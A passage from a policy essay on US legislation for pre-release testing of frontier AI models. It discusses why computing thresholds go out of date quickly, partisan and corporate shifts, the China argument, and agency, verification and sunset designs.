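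At the same time, dangerous models could escape the law, because training a model to a given level of ability takes less computing every year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows how long it would take before an equally capable model needed fewer than 10^26 operations, starting from Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of, and from a run five times larger.

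| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations | Model trained with 2.5 × 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 28 months | 56 months |
| Tenfold | 8 months | 17 months |
| Fiftyfold | 5 months | 10 months |

The range is wide because companies publish little about their training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a figure slightly above the table's fastest case. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates efficiency gains of only about threefold a year, but it infers them from the price of running models, not the cost of training them.

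This problem also occurs with actual models. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capability score. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147. Less than seven months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 with an estimated 86 times less computing than Grok 4. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5, came out a month after Grok 4 and scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5.

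The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, so the figure for Kimi leaves out any computing that went into the model it learned from. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's low figure to new methods for training models to reason, which had cut the computing needed in the main phase of training roughly tenfold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* had warned in February 2025 that nearly every major AI regulation relied on an assumption that such methods undermined.

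Legislators trying to correct the threshold would face two goals that require opposite changes. They would have to raise it about fivefold a year to keep covering only the largest models, but lower it about tenfold a year to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability. After three years, the threshold would be about 10^28 under the first policy and 10^23 under the second. At least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 by May 2025.

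Engineers can't determine the right threshold, because it depends on whether the law is meant to monitor a few powerful companies or a particular danger. Each time the threshold needed correcting, start-ups would lobby for a higher one and safety groups for a lower one. The 14-day limit on embryo research, by contrast, needed no correction for 25 years.

### Companies, China and accidents

Companies have changed sides on AI rules within months. Musk reportedly helped stop the first draft of Trump's testing order in May 2026, and by mid-September xAI's leadership was among those asking for more government oversight. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* quotes Anthropic calling the June order "an important step". Later that month, Anthropic lost access to its market for Fable 5, though Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the restrictions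 were temporary. A company's support for a testing law may therefore depend on who would run the tests, and its position when the law passes is weak evidence of its position two years later.

Competition with China gives opponents of AI legislation an argument that hardly came up over seat belts or embryo research, though opponents of climate laws have long used it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium on AI development. The effect of testing on the American lead is easier to estimate. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. A 30-day review would use up about a seventh of the average lead, and a 90-day review nearly half.

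These delays would not add up across models, because a developer can train a new model while officials test the last one. Each model would come out one to three months later, unless it failed its tests. The developer could also keep using the model for its own research during testing. The argument is therefore much stronger against a pause than against a short test, but a politician can use it against either.

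Each Chinese release also strengthens or weakens the argument. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories had too little computing power to reach the frontier. Days later Moonshot released Kimi K3. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes Moonshot's president as saying that limited computing power had forced the company to concentrate on research and efficiency. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to* rates the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and below Fable 5, which is lower than Fortune's headline placed it.

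Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concluded in April that efficiency probably couldn't make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, and that the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Even if that is right, opponents of a testing law could blame the law for the next impressive Chinese model. Supporters would struggle to prove them wrong, since nobody would know how far ahead American companies would have been without it.

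Concern about China doesn't always divide the parties. The National Law Review lists chip export controls among the AI measures most likely to pass the new Congress. Republicans who reject testing as a burden on business may accept it as a way to protect American banks and power stations from attack.

Accidents could also narrow or widen the gap between the parties. In the earlier thermostat example, a testing law left 69% of Party A and 31% of Party B wanting stricter rules, a gap of 38 percentage points. If an accident made everyone want rules two points stricter on the example's scale, the shares would rise to 93% and 69%, and the gap would fall to 24 percentage points. If only Party A reacted, the gap would grow to 62 percentage points.

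Which of these happens probably depends on who describes the danger. After the Mythos announcement, Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped convene an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms, and the administration moved towards testing. The September warnings came from the companies and their employees, and the leaders of the two parties in the House drew opposite conclusions. Two episodes are too few to establish a rule, especially since the second came weeks before an election.

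Once a testing law is in force, people will also ask whether a model involved in an incident had passed its tests. If it had, opponents can call the tests useless and supporters can call them too weak. If it was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, opponents can say that the law burdened American companies for nothing. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by only six to seven months, according to an October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a law's duties start 18 months after passage, open-weight models could easily by then have the abilities that frightened Congress.

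A period without a visible rise in harm may not settle the dispute over AI risk either. Epoch's polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Fable 5's launch. Supporters of regulation can credit the companies' caution for this, while opponents can say the alarm was exaggerated.

### Designs meant to keep up

Congress could leave the threshold and the tests to a technical agency, which could revise them without a vote. The most likely choice is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing office. Trump's June order already replaces a computing threshold with a test of ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using classified tests of their hacking skill. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*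 reports that companies have considerable influence over the definition. A test of ability goes out of date more slowly than a computing threshold, but voters can't check a secret test. An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute also warned that officials could use this discretion against companies they were in disputes with.

A president who opposed the law could also appoint an agency head who shared that view. That matters more for AI than for drugs or cars. If the FDA stopped updating its rules, companies would still have to prove that new medicines worked. If an AI agency left a threshold of 10^26 alone, abilities the law had covered could fall outside it within 8 to 17 months, judging by the table's middle row. This would require no announcement from the agency head and no repeal by Congress. Congress could guard against this by writing into the law an automatic yearly adjustment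 to the threshold, which would apply unless the agency gave public reasons for a different one. This would give opponents a formula to attack, but the agency could no longer weaken the law by doing nothing.

CAISI's recent history shows how exposed such an agency can be. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported in July 2026 that the office was losing its second director in three months. Fall's departure may mean little, since a Commerce Department official said his appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). More worryingly, the White House reportedly removed his predecessor, Collin Burns, after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Many qualified testers have worked for AI developers, so if each administration rejects people from a company it dislikes, the agency will have trouble keeping its staff. Jay Obernolte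 wants to make CAISI permanent by law, which would protect the office but not its staff or its standards.

Independent verification bodies would spread the power more widely. Hadfield helped to develop this idea, and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act adopted it. CAISI would decide how much risk was acceptable, and licensed private organisations would test the models and report at least twice a year. If they found a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Hadfield argues that private bodies are needed because adequate tests don't exist yet, and a market for testing would attract people and money to develop them. A few small groups such as METR and Apollo Research now do much of this work with whatever access the developers grant.

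This design would make the law harder for a hostile president to disable, since a state attorney general could still go to court. But most state attorneys general are elected with a party label. A Democratic attorney general might sue over a model that a Republican administration had praised, or the reverse. CAISI would still set the standard, so its director's views would matter almost as much as before. The law would be less likely to lapse quietly, but open conflict would be more likely.

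Scheduled reviews look safer, because the law stays in force if a review ends in deadlock, but it is hard to choose how often to hold them. Congress renews the FDA's fee programme every five years, but at the current rate the computing used in the largest AI training runs would grow about 3,000-fold in that time. An annual review would keep up better, but it would also give lobbyists a chance to contest the law every year, much as the yearly renewal of a spending clause prolongs the American dispute over embryo research.

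A threshold that moves with the technology would need fewer reviews. The law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much computing as the largest one. In Epoch's middle projection, only 11 notable models released in 2030 would meet that test, compared with more than 200 above the fixed threshold by then. This would exempt smaller companies and remove one recurring argument. Congress would still need a separate rule for older abilities that become cheap enough for anyone to reproduce.

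A sunset clause forces legislators to revisit an outdated law, but it also lets opponents end the law by blocking a vote, as happened with the assault weapons ban. Rapid change in AI makes renewal easier to block. Supporters of the ban could ask the Senate to renew the same text after ten years, but an AI law would need rewriting after three or four, and its supporters might disagree about how. Congress could reduce this risk by making the testing duties expire on the same day as any preemption of state laws, so that companies that wanted to keep the preemption would have a reason to support renewal. It could also let only the technical details expire and keep the basic duty to test.

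### How speed might help

A law passed early could also be less divisive. The parties split over climate change after their leaders had sent opposing signals for many years, which gave voters time to make those views part of their political identity. The signals on AI have been less consistent. On the same day in September, Trump ally Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders each called for restrictions on the technology. If a law passes before the parties settle their positions, many voters may come to see compulsory testing as normal before they learn which party opposes it.

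Identities can also form quickly, which weakens this argument. In 2020, Americans divided by party within months over masks and lockdowns, which hardly anyone had thought about the year before. But masks affected everyone's daily life, which AI testing wouldn't.

Rapid change also makes current opposition a less reliable guide to future opposition. The National Law Review suggests that the midterm defeat could lead Republicans to reconsider their resistance, and it cites an October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. In under 17 months, the president went from cancelling a reporting duty to requesting 30 days of government testing, so he might sign a bill in 2027 that he would have vetoed in 2026. He might also turn against it a year later, when it would be much harder to undo.

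The best argument for starting with a modest law is that it would train inspectors. CAISI had survived the change of president, so when the administration decided in 2026 that it wanted to examine models before release, the government already had people who could do it. A former official told CyberScoop that companies had to guide earlier evaluations closely, but that the government now felt ready to test the models itself. An institution that Republicans had distrusted became useful to a Republican administration within about two years. CAISI had no statutory basis, so a law wasn't strictly necessary, but a law could have given it a secure budget and a right to see every model.

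A modest law could also produce facts that both parties accept. Hadfield points out that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal. House Democrats have asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, but Republicans may suspect that Democrats will use the list for partisan ends. If the law required companies to report every incident to one office, both parties would have the same numbers, as they did for car safety once road deaths were counted. The numbers would help only if the law defined incidents broadly enough. California's definition left out the Hugging Face hack, the incident people most wanted to know about.
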